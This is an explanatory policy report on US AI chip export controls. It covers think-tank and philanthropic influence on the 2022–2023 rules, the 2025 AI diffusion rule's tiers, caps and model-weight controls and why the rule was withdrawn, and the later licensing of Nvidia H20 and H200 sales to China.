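Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, resents the idea that anyone duped the government. He told VentureBeat in January 2024 that many officials had worked on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". His company, Gladstone AI, takes no philanthropic money, but it offers AI testing and education to the government, so he has his own reasons to stress the government's expertise.

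The 2022 rule's focus on AI chips is harder to explain without the CSET group. The first Trump administration's measures targeted particular companies and chipmaking. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, almost nobody in Washington was thinking about data center GPUs, and most of those who were had spent years studying AI. Chhabra's recollection that language models were already a big focus in 2022 also supports this explanation. Most likely, the United States would have tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking under almost any president, and the CSET group got AI chips included earlier than they otherwise would have been.

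That still doesn't make the group's motives longtermist. When an Effective Altruism Forum post shared Jacobin's 2023 article, commenters argued over whether Schmidt was a longtermist. One pointed out that many people have warned about existential risk from AI without being longtermists. The same caution applies to Buchanan and Chhabra, who had careers in national security before CSET hired them.

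### Matheny's remark about RAND

In October 2023 Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important executive action he expected the White House to take the following week. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes the remark as evidence of RAND's significant influence on Biden's AI policy.

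There is strong evidence that RAND influenced Biden's executive order on AI safety. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially of the section on reporting requirements for developers of powerful models. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions.

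Matheny's remark is the only evidence of RAND's role in the export controls. The new controls were presumably the October 2023 update, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying the density formula to sending a report that someone read. Matheny was also speaking to his own staff, which gave him a reason to emphasize the importance of their work. Given The Wire China's account of four departments fighting over the threshold, the remark is good evidence that officials consulted RAND but weak evidence that RAND changed the outcome.

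That autumn Matheny was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. According to VentureBeat he stayed until the end of 2023, though Cruz's letter, written in September 2024, still lists him as a member. The head of an organisation that was advising on chip controls was therefore also helping to oversee a company that stood to benefit from them. This is why critics keep bringing up his role at the trust, though nothing public suggests that it affected RAND's advice.

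### The grants and the fellows

Open Philanthropy also supported the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, records a large grant to CNAS in *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. The table combines Good Ventures' records with the sums that the Washington Examiner and Cruz's letter give for CSET and RAND.

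| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launching the center |
| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.15 million over three years | AI policy and governance |
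| CNAS | After July 2022 | $8.32 million over three years | AI policy and governance |
| RAND | 2023 | $16 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| Horizon Institute | At its founding | $2.9 million | Seed funding |
| Horizon Institute | 2023 | $11.8 million | Support from Good Ventures |

Together these grants come to about $146 million, and CSET received 70% of it. None of the stated purposes mentions export controls, but grants for general support let researchers choose what to work on, and CSET's chose chips early. When CSET received its third grant, its director, Dewey Murdick, told Georgetown's student newspaper that the first round had been a risk and that the new money was "a huge tangible validation" of the center's influence on policy (The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*).

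Younger safety groups in turn drew on the older security groups. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described a wave of new organisations, some of which wanted tighter limits on chip exports. An unnamed source told Matsakis that one of them, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was coordinating with CNAS. Both had received money from Open Philanthropy, the institute through another nonprofit. Neither organisation replied to her questions.

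The Horizon Institute for Public Service has drawn the most criticism because it puts people inside the government. It pays the salaries of technology specialists who work temporarily in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. Its co-founder and senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, called this covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

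The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. Two had worked directly on export controls. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls". The other, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, studied whether the controls could reduce risks from the combination of AI and biology. Reducing such risks is the safety argument for chip controls, and a safety donor was paying for the fellow's work.

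Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows work on policies in which their funders have a stake. Cruz went further in 2024, claiming that large AI companies were using such staff to pursue an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration. Cruz could point to the fact that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Moskovitz's stake had reportedly grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

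Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum, and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Host offices decide what fellows work on. A source close to the institute told the newspaper that some fellows are sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism, and some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic claims.

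That answers the charge of indoctrination better than the charge of influence. An organisation that holds no position can still shift policy through the kind of experts it supplies, and Congress has few other specialists in AI hardware. But an office that asks for a chip specialist usually has plans already. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow while his staff wrote letters with Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China, and he then introduced the GAIN AI Act. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The fellow may have written some of it, but Republicans in Congress had been asking for tougher chip rules for years.

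### Anthropic's two arguments and its interest

Anthropic, whose founders were concerned about AI safety and which hired Chhabra, argues for the controls on both safety and security grounds. In early 2025 it urged the new Trump administration to keep the export controls it had inherited, but the administration withdrew one of them, the AI diffusion rule. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that American hardware shouldn't power Chinese data centers that "compete with U.S. companies" for customers around the world. This is as much a commercial argument as a security one, because Anthropic is one of those companies.

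The controls help Anthropic in at least two ways. Chinese developers with fewer chips have a harder time matching its models or serving their own cheaply, and chips that Nvidia can't sell to China may go to American buyers instead. The controls also cost Anthropic little because it sells no chips, whereas China provided 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022 and 13% in 2024, according to The Wire China. Anthropic has less to lose than most AI developers from annoying Nvidia because it trains partly on Amazon's chips.

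Anthropic therefore has safety, security and commercial reasons to support the controls, and its support doesn't show which matters most to it. The company could show its priorities by backing measures that would cost it money. Its financial interest is a reason to check its claims about China but doesn't make them false. The same is true of Nvidia's claims on the other side of the debate.

Amodei's plan for using the lead differs from the safety proposals of Belfield and O'Keefe. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Transformer describes it, a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a militarily superior alliance. Amodei credited this "entente strategy" to a RAND draft. Belfield would ask China to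 regulate its frontier developers and admit inspectors, which its government might conceivably do in exchange for chips, whereas Amodei's condition would require the Communist Party to give up power. Such a plan appeals to hawks but leaves very little room for the bargain that many safety advocates hoped the controls would make possible.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same legal authority on Anthropic, sending it a private letter that restricted foreign access to its newest models. The department had earlier used this kind of notice to restrict Nvidia's chips. McGuire, the former AI commission researcher, explained on ChinaTalk that the law can treat giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the restriction also applied to Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026)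 takes the episode as a sign that Washington and Silicon Valley both now treat AI as an instrument of great-power competition, and disagrees with those who saw a clash between them. The episode at least showed Anthropic that a government with broad powers over AI exports may use them on companies its supporters did not have in mind.

### Shared people, separate goals

The two groups did more than support the same policy separately. They shared staff, a major funder and a proposal to control chipmaking equipment, which CSET had put forward two years before the rule. But they never agreed on what the controls were for. Most of the cooperation came through the careers of a few people, above all Matheny, and the closest thing to formal coordination in the public record is what Matsakis reported about the institute and CNAS. The shared funder didn't impose a single position either. Transformer,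 which calls the story of an AI race with China overstated and dangerous, discloses that it gets most of its money from the same donor.

The 2022 and 2023 chip rules contain nothing that only safety advocates wanted, which is one measure of each side's influence. The rules restrict sales based on a chip's speed, its buyer and its destination, and no buyer can earn a licence by testing its models or accepting inspectors. Safety advocates got their own policy in Biden's executive order, which required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but left the chip controls on China in force.

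## What was the AI diffusion rule, and why was it withdrawn?

One week before Trump took office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It was the administration's broadest rule on AI chips. Earlier controls had dealt with China and with countries from which chips might reach it. The new rule required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any country, capped how much computing power most countries could buy, and placed the first American export control on the weights of AI models. On May 13, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule would hold back American companies and damage relations with friendly countries.

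### Why officials looked beyond China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that officials had earlier tried to keep China from buying any advanced chips because they judged that even small numbers could help a hostile army. The 2025 rule dealt with quantities large enough to train a frontier model. These worried officials wherever the chips ended up, because Chinese companies had already bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and stolen model weights could end up anywhere.

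BIS also saw reasons to allow exports. Foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and American developers might need to build large data centers abroad to stay ahead. The bureau therefore required a licence for every destination but made exceptions for countries and companies it trusted, and most of the dispute over the rule was about who qualified for them.

### Three groups of countries

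The first group consisted of 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies there could buy any number of chips without a licence if they certified that they wouldn't pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. Headquarters mattered as much as location, so a Polish company's data center in Germany didn't qualify.

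The rule was strictest for Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Officials would still deny export license applications for these places by default.

All other countries fell into a middle group of about 120, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The group included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, labels the three groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, and the phrase "Tier 2 country" itself soon became a grievance.

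Buyers in the middle group could place small orders without a licence. Larger orders needed one, which BIS would approve by default until the buyer's country reached its cap for 2025 to 2027, and refuse after that. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these agreements as aligning a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

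The rule also gave separate allowances to "validated end users", data center companies that BIS had vetted and that agreed to strict security. A company from the first group could get a single authorisation for all non-embargoed countries, provided it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power inside the group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A company from the middle group could apply for authorisation in one country at a time, with a ceiling that rose every quarter. BIS set those ceilings to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced developers to need.

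### What could a buyer in Poland have ordered?

Poland, a NATO member that hosts thousands of American troops, was in the middle group. The table shows what its buyers could have ordered. The rule sets its limits in TPP, which the third column converts into H100s.

| Route | Limit | In H100s | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 | No licence, but the exporter must sell directly and the buyer must certify its total for the year |
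| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP for all of Poland, 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 | Approval presumed until the cap is full |
| Ordinary licence after a government agreement | Up to 1,580 million TPP for all of Poland | about 100,000 | Polish commitments on protecting the chips |
| Polish trusted operator | 1,582.5 million TPP per company by the end of 2025, 5,064 million by 2027 | about 100,000, then 320,000 | Vetting, security standards and an arrangement between the two governments |
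| American trusted operator building in Poland | 7% of the company's AI computing power worldwide | depends on the company | Vetting and security standards |

A Polish university's order for 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, would have been small enough to need no licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the exporter would only have had to notify officials and send them the university's certificate. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to be this small.

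A Warsaw company that wanted 10,000 H100s would have needed a licence for 158 million TPP, about a fifth of Poland's three-year cap. Four such orders would have fitted under the cap, but a fifth order would have exceeded it by about 0.2%. The company placing that fifth order could have rented computing power from a trusted operator, applied to become one itself, or pressed the Polish government to sign an agreement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips that went to trusted operators did not count against the country's cap.

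BIS defined the "50,000-chip" cap by total processing performance (TPP), so it allowed fewer chips as chips got faster. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a buyer choosing it would have reached Poland's limit at roughly 22,000 chips.

### Security conditions and the control on model weights

Trusted operators had to meet the standard that the American government sets for cloud systems holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the detailed conditions. Rooms that held servers could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm and could respond within 15 minutes. Operators had to report twice a year how many chips they had and where. They also had to end any dependence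 on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment. An operator from the middle group also had to show that it could verify that its chips hadn't left the country, for instance by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby.

Trusted operators could not use more than 10^26 total operations to train a model outside the first group of countries without permission, or rent out chips for that purpose to companies from outside that group. The same threshold determined which model weights needed an export licence.

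Suppose an American developer had trained a model above the threshold and kept its weights private. It could store them in its own data center in Singapore if the site met the main security conditions. It would need a license to give them to a Singaporean company, and officials would deny one by default. Customers in Singapore could still use the model over the internet. The weights control also covered models trained abroad if their developers had used chips under American jurisdiction.

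BIS used training compute as a stand-in for a model's capability and acknowledged that better measures might appear. The rule denied license applications by default because a theft of model weights could not be undone. A terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's full abilities and run it without the developer's safeguards.

The rule let anyone publish model weights openly without a licence. BIS judged that, for the time being, open models brought more benefit than risk and were weaker than the best private ones. It also exempted any private model less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. That was reasonable as far as theft was concerned, but it meant that one strong open model from any country, including China, would have left fewer private models under US control.

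Poland's cap would not have kept it below the training threshold. An H100's listed speed is 989 trillion operations per second, so 50,000 of them running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in 23 days. Real training runs get perhaps a third to a half of that speed, so a single company with Poland's entire allowance could have reached the threshold in about two months. The cap was meant to keep countries like Poland a step behind the frontier as it moved, and BIS said that buyers there could develop any model short of the frontier.

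### Which fears did the rule answer?

The caps on chips mostly addressed the security hawks' concerns. A warehouse of Nvidia servers in a country with weak export enforcement is an obvious source for Chinese buyers, and a national cap limits how many chips they can get this way. The reports on chip inventories and the ban on Chinese equipment had the same purpose.

The rule also limited data centers in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had cheap energy and plenty of money to spend on AI, and the Emirati company G42 had used Huawei equipment before agreeing to remove it. An American cloud company could build data centers there, but it could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in either country.

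The controls on model weights and the security requirements for data centers addressed the hawks' fear that China would steal an American model and the safety advocates' fear that anyone might. Keeping the largest training runs in the United States and 18 trusted countries also put them where governments could regulate them, which is much of what Sastry, Heim and their colleagues had hoped to achieve by governing compute. In one passage, the Bureau of Industry and Security made an argument much like those of safety advocates. It expected that spreading the most advanced weights and largest clusters in stages would allow people to understand each generation's risks more fully and develop safety measures before the technology was available worldwide.

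The rule had no way to make that happen. Its conditions covered who held the chips and weights, and how securely, so a developer could meet them all without testing its model for dangerous abilities. Like Belfield's proposed agreement, the rule offered chips in return for commitments, but those commitments concerned security rather than the regulation of developers.

### Who was for it and who was against

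Days before the rule came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a China hawk who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, jointly argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the new administration should keep and strengthen chip controls. Supporters of such controls were similarly mixed, including John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, and hawks at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

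Opposition also came from both parties, including Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Nvidia called the rule a bureaucratic mess drafted in secret. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, claimed it would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80% and give that share to China. Oracle had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia three months earlier, and the 7% limit could well have constrained that investment.

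Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said the company could meet the security standards, but in February 2025 he asked the Trump administration to drop the caps on countries in the middle group. He argued that customers there could not count on a supply of American chips and would turn to China.

Several governments objected too. On the day the rule came out, two European Commission members expressed concern about its limits on some EU members and said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers complained that their country deserved better from an ally.

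### Anthropic and Nvidia quarrel in public

On April 30, 2025, two weeks before the compliance date, Anthropic published a statement asking the government to keep the rule with three changes. It wanted middle-group countries with secure data centers to be able to get more chips through agreements between governments. It wanted BIS to lower the limit for small orders, because a buyer could get 1,700 H100s, which cost about $40 million, without review. It also wanted Congress to give BIS more money for enforcement.

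The limit on small orders was a weakness because BIS relied on each buyer to certify its own total. A smuggler with ten front companies could have ordered 17,000 H100s a year without a licence. Anthropic warned that Chinese buyers set up shell companies in third countries for purposes like this.

Anthropic's post claimed that smugglers had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy belly and packed GPUs with live lobsters. In response, an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American companies should focus on innovation instead of telling tall tales about large, heavy electronics, and that the United States could not win in AI by manipulating regulators.

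Nvidia was right about the pregnancy story, which comes from a 2022 case where Chinese customs officers stopped a woman at the Macau border with about 200 ordinary computer processors, not AI chips. A server rack is too big to smuggle under a fake pregnant belly. But Nvidia's joke didn't address the point about shell companies, which buyers would have used to exploit the rule.

Both companies were also defending their businesses, and Nvidia stood to lose sales in about 120 countries. But one of Anthropic's three proposals would have allowed more chip exports, which is hard to explain if Anthropic was trying to corner the supply.

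### Hawks against hawks

The hardest argument was among people who all said they wanted to beat China. One side thought the United States should closely control exports of its technology to third countries, because whoever hosts the largest computing clusters gains power and because some chips sent abroad end up in China. The other side thought the United States would win by making the world depend on its chips and software before Huawei could offer an alternative.

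David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the second camp. He thought the Biden administration had treated friendly countries as suspects. He also dismissed the risk of diversion, arguing that a modern server rack weighs about two tons and that an inspector can visit a data center and count the racks. That is a fair answer to physical smuggling, but it doesn't address Chinese companies that rent the chips without moving them. Inspections also require inspectors and records, which the diffusion rule would have provided.

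Some legislators who were strict about China agreed with Sacks on third countries. In April 2025 a group of Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would drive buyers in middle-group countries towards Chinese suppliers. One of them was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who later sponsored a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Turkel, who objected to limits on allies, took a similar view.

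The worry about Huawei came from mobile networks, where Chinese equipment had spread across much of the world before Washington reacted. In 2025 the threat in AI chips was much further off. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and that most or all would go to buyers in China. Huawei couldn't meet demand at home, so it was not about to take over the market in countries like Poland or Malaysia. The second camp has a better case over a decade, because buyers who build their software around one company's chips rarely switch. But the rule's caps ran only to 2027, and BIS planned to review them every year.

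### The withdrawal

In early May a Commerce Department spokesperson called the rule overly complex and bureaucratic and promised a simpler one. On May 13 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the withdrawal, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler told his enforcement staff not to apply it. The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* quotes his promise of a "bold, inclusive strategy" to share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

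Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three pieces of guidance that BIS issued the same day. The first, a policy statement, warned that exporters and cloud providers might need a licence if they knew that chips would be used to train AI models for military or weapons programmes in China and other embargoed countries. The second described warning signs of diversion. The third dealt with Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS thought their makers had probably broken American export law, which anyone who knowingly deals in such goods also breaks. In its first press release, BIS said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world was a violation, but a few days later it revised the release to mention only risks. None of the three limited how many chips a country could buy or covered model weights.

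### Were the objections sound?

The objections about cost to industry were mostly weak. Oracle's figure of 80% is hard to reconcile with a rule that left 18 rich countries unrestricted and exempted small orders almost everywhere else. American cloud companies could still put up to half of their computing power abroad. Nvidia was also selling every advanced chip it could get made, so in the short run chips kept out of Malaysia would have been sold elsewhere, such as in Texas. Nvidia's complaint that the rule covered ordinary gaming hardware was largely wrong, because BIS had extended the exception for chips not meant for data centers to every country outside the embargoed group. BIS expected about 800 extra filings a year, few for an industry of this size, though the guards, audits and windowless rooms would have cost far more than the paperwork.

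Smith's version of the cost argument was better. A company plans to use a data center for fifteen years or more, and a Polish customer could not know what the cap would be in 2028. That uncertainty can lose a sale even if the cap never limits what the customer buys.

The rule was open to a strong diplomatic objection because it put only ten of the EU's 27 members in the first group, even though goods move freely within the EU's single market. BIS named two tests for the first group, which were whether a government had measures to prevent diversion and whether its companies would use advanced AI in ways that served common interests. It did not explain why Ireland passed and Poland failed. Few Polish buyers would ever have come near the limit, but Poland's government could still resent being left out of the first group.

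The rule also had practical problems. BIS had to keep a running count of the chips licensed to each country, first come, first served, so one large order could use up the allocation that a hospital or a rival buyer would want a year later. BIS tried to discourage hoarding by requiring firm purchase orders and letting licences expire after a year. It last updated its public table of national totals on February 10, 2025, less than a month after the counting started.

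BIS could have fixed most of these faults without withdrawing the rule. It could have moved the rest of NATO and the EU into the first group, lowered the limit for small orders, as Anthropic proposed, or dropped the national caps and kept the security standards, as Microsoft wanted. The administration instead withdrew the whole rule, including the control on model weights, which was a minor part of the dispute.

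### What came afterwards

BIS probably never finished rescinding the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the May announcement as the start of a rescission, with a formal notice and a replacement rule to follow. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that BIS gave no date for either. In March 2026 a copy of the export regulations on the trade website CustomsMobile still listed the three licence exceptions that the rule had created. Such copies can be out of date, but no formal notice appears to have followed by December 2026. If none did, the rule remained in the regulations, suspended only by an instruction to enforcement staff that a later under secretary could reverse.

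No single rule replaced the diffusion rule, and in the Gulf, deals took the place of general rules. Trump was in Riyadh on the day of the withdrawal, and Nvidia announced there that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state company. Reuters then reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Under the diffusion rule, G42 could have held at most about 140,000 B200s by 2027, even as a trusted operator. Its share of the new agreement would have passed that limit in under eighteen months. Moolenaar's committee warned that making such deals without a new chip rule gave the Chinese Communist Party an opening.

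The administration made promoting AI exports its general policy. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order on exporting American AI technology, and in October the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program to carry it out. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, the department selects complete packages of American AI technology and promotes them to foreign buyers. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited companies to propose packages between April and June 2026. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad restored limits on large foreign clusters, but only those used by Chinese companies and others from embargoed countries.

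Controls on models came back in a different form. The diffusion rule had public criteria for model weights and let the permanent foreign staff of American companies keep working with their employer's models without a licence. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was private and made no such exception.

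## Why did the Trump administration license chip sales to China?

The Trump administration tightened controls on China while it was preparing to scrap the diffusion rule. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2023 limits. Eight months later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

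The administration and Nvidia argued mainly that keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips would deprive Huawei of customers and keep the United States ahead. They also cited the revenue from the sales. At the time, the United States and China were negotiating over trade, and China could threaten to withhold the rare earth metals that American manufacturers need. Few of the chips reached mainland China, largely because Beijing wouldn't let them in.

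### Three months without the H20

In a filing that April, Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government was worried the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the licence requirement would last for the "indefinite future". A single H20 is weak for training, but a buyer can link thousands of them. Older rules already restricted supplying chips for very large Chinese supercomputers. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, quotes a policy group that thought Tencent had very likely broken those rules by installing H20s in a facility where it trained a large model.

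Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion, for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the license requirement began, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter. It expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

In July, the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia and AMD that they could resume selling the H20 and MI308 chips, respectively, to China. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, attributes the reversal to intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had just held meetings at the White House and in Beijing.

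Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20 or better. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote to him that the H20 was far better than anything China could make itself and would greatly help Chinese AI, according to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*, an Arabic-language report. Some of Trump's own officials also privately opposed the sales, according to the same report.

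### Fifteen percent, then twenty-five

In August the administration required Nvidia and AMD to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in exchange for the licences, an arrangement Becher calls unprecedented.

The arrangement was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. Officials could call the payments voluntary, but a company that needs a licence would find it hard to refuse. A court was unlikely to rule on the arrangement, because the companies with the clearest right to sue were the two that had agreed to pay. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in late August that the government had not yet codified the requirement in a regulation, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of the call.

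The licenses brought in hardly any money. Lutnick had said on CNBC that the United States would sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the remark angered officials in China, where the opium trade is still remembered, and that they quickly told developers not to buy H20s. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* gives security concerns as Beijing's reason. Nvidia, which had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, stopped making them.

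Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, hoped to sell between $2 billion and $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the politics improved. The politics did not improve, and Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises Nvidia's November filing, puts total H20 revenue under the licences at about $50 million. The government's 15% share would have been $7.5 million.

For the H200, the government raised its share to 25% and found a better legal basis for collecting it. Import tariffs are legal, and the government can collect its 25% as a tariff if Nvidia's chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, as Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* explains. JD Supra (2026) says the tariff was imposed under Section 232, a trade law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. The tariff and the export rule use the same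 performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The export rule also makes sure that the chips pass through the United States. Only exports from the United States get case-by-case review, and officials still presume denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China. So even a seller with a licence has to bring the chips into the United States and pay the tariff before it can ship them to China. Economically, this seems no different from a tax on exports. A court might agree, but Nvidia has no more reason to sue than it had in August.

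### What the January 2026 rule required

Trump announced the H200 decision on December 8, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote it into the regulations on January 15. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well under both limits. AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, is much closer to them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 by AMD's published figures, so officials probably drew the limits around that chip. The rule covers only models that were already on sale in the United States, which stops a company from designing a new chip for China that falls just under the limits.

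A seller that wants case-by-case review has to certify several things:

- American customers won't wait longer for any advanced chip because of the sale, and the chips for China won't take factory capacity from chips for Americans.
- The model's total exports to China, measured in TPP, won't exceed half of what American customers have received since it went on sale.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips, and neither will a company on the Entity List. These users may not rent them over the internet either.
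- A buyer that rents out the chips will screen its customers, and the seller will give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment to check that the chips are what the seller says they are.

The administration let Nvidia sell to China only under certain conditions. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that at a January hearing Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed to the ban on military users and the limits on remote access. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, wasn't reassured. He noted that the Justice Department had just broken up a network accused of smuggling or trying to smuggle at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China.

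The ban on military users relies on the definitions in export law and does not refer to the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies. Companies on that list could therefore qualify, and several did.

Another condition may be stricter than BIS intended. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule forbids it to publish any model it trained on licensed H200s. It is unclear how BIS would enforce this against a company based in Hangzhou.

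The rule also makes it easier for Chinese companies to get chips for use in China than abroad. Officials still presume they will deny a license if one of these companies wants the same chips for a data center in Malaysia. This makes much more sense if the goal is to take Huawei's customers in China than if it is to keep computing power away from the Chinese state.

Nvidia was in direct contact with the officials working on the H200 terms. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, told more than a dozen of them that he had met with Trump and Huang and that "He wants this to go fast", presumably meaning the president.

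### Approvals and deliveries

Sales were slow to start. *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (Business Standard, 2025), a Reuters story, reported that Nvidia planned to start with 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock. On February 24, 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia hadn't sold any, according to *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The first licence came by mid-March. *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren read it and called for legislation, though the law barred them from disclosing the licence's contents.

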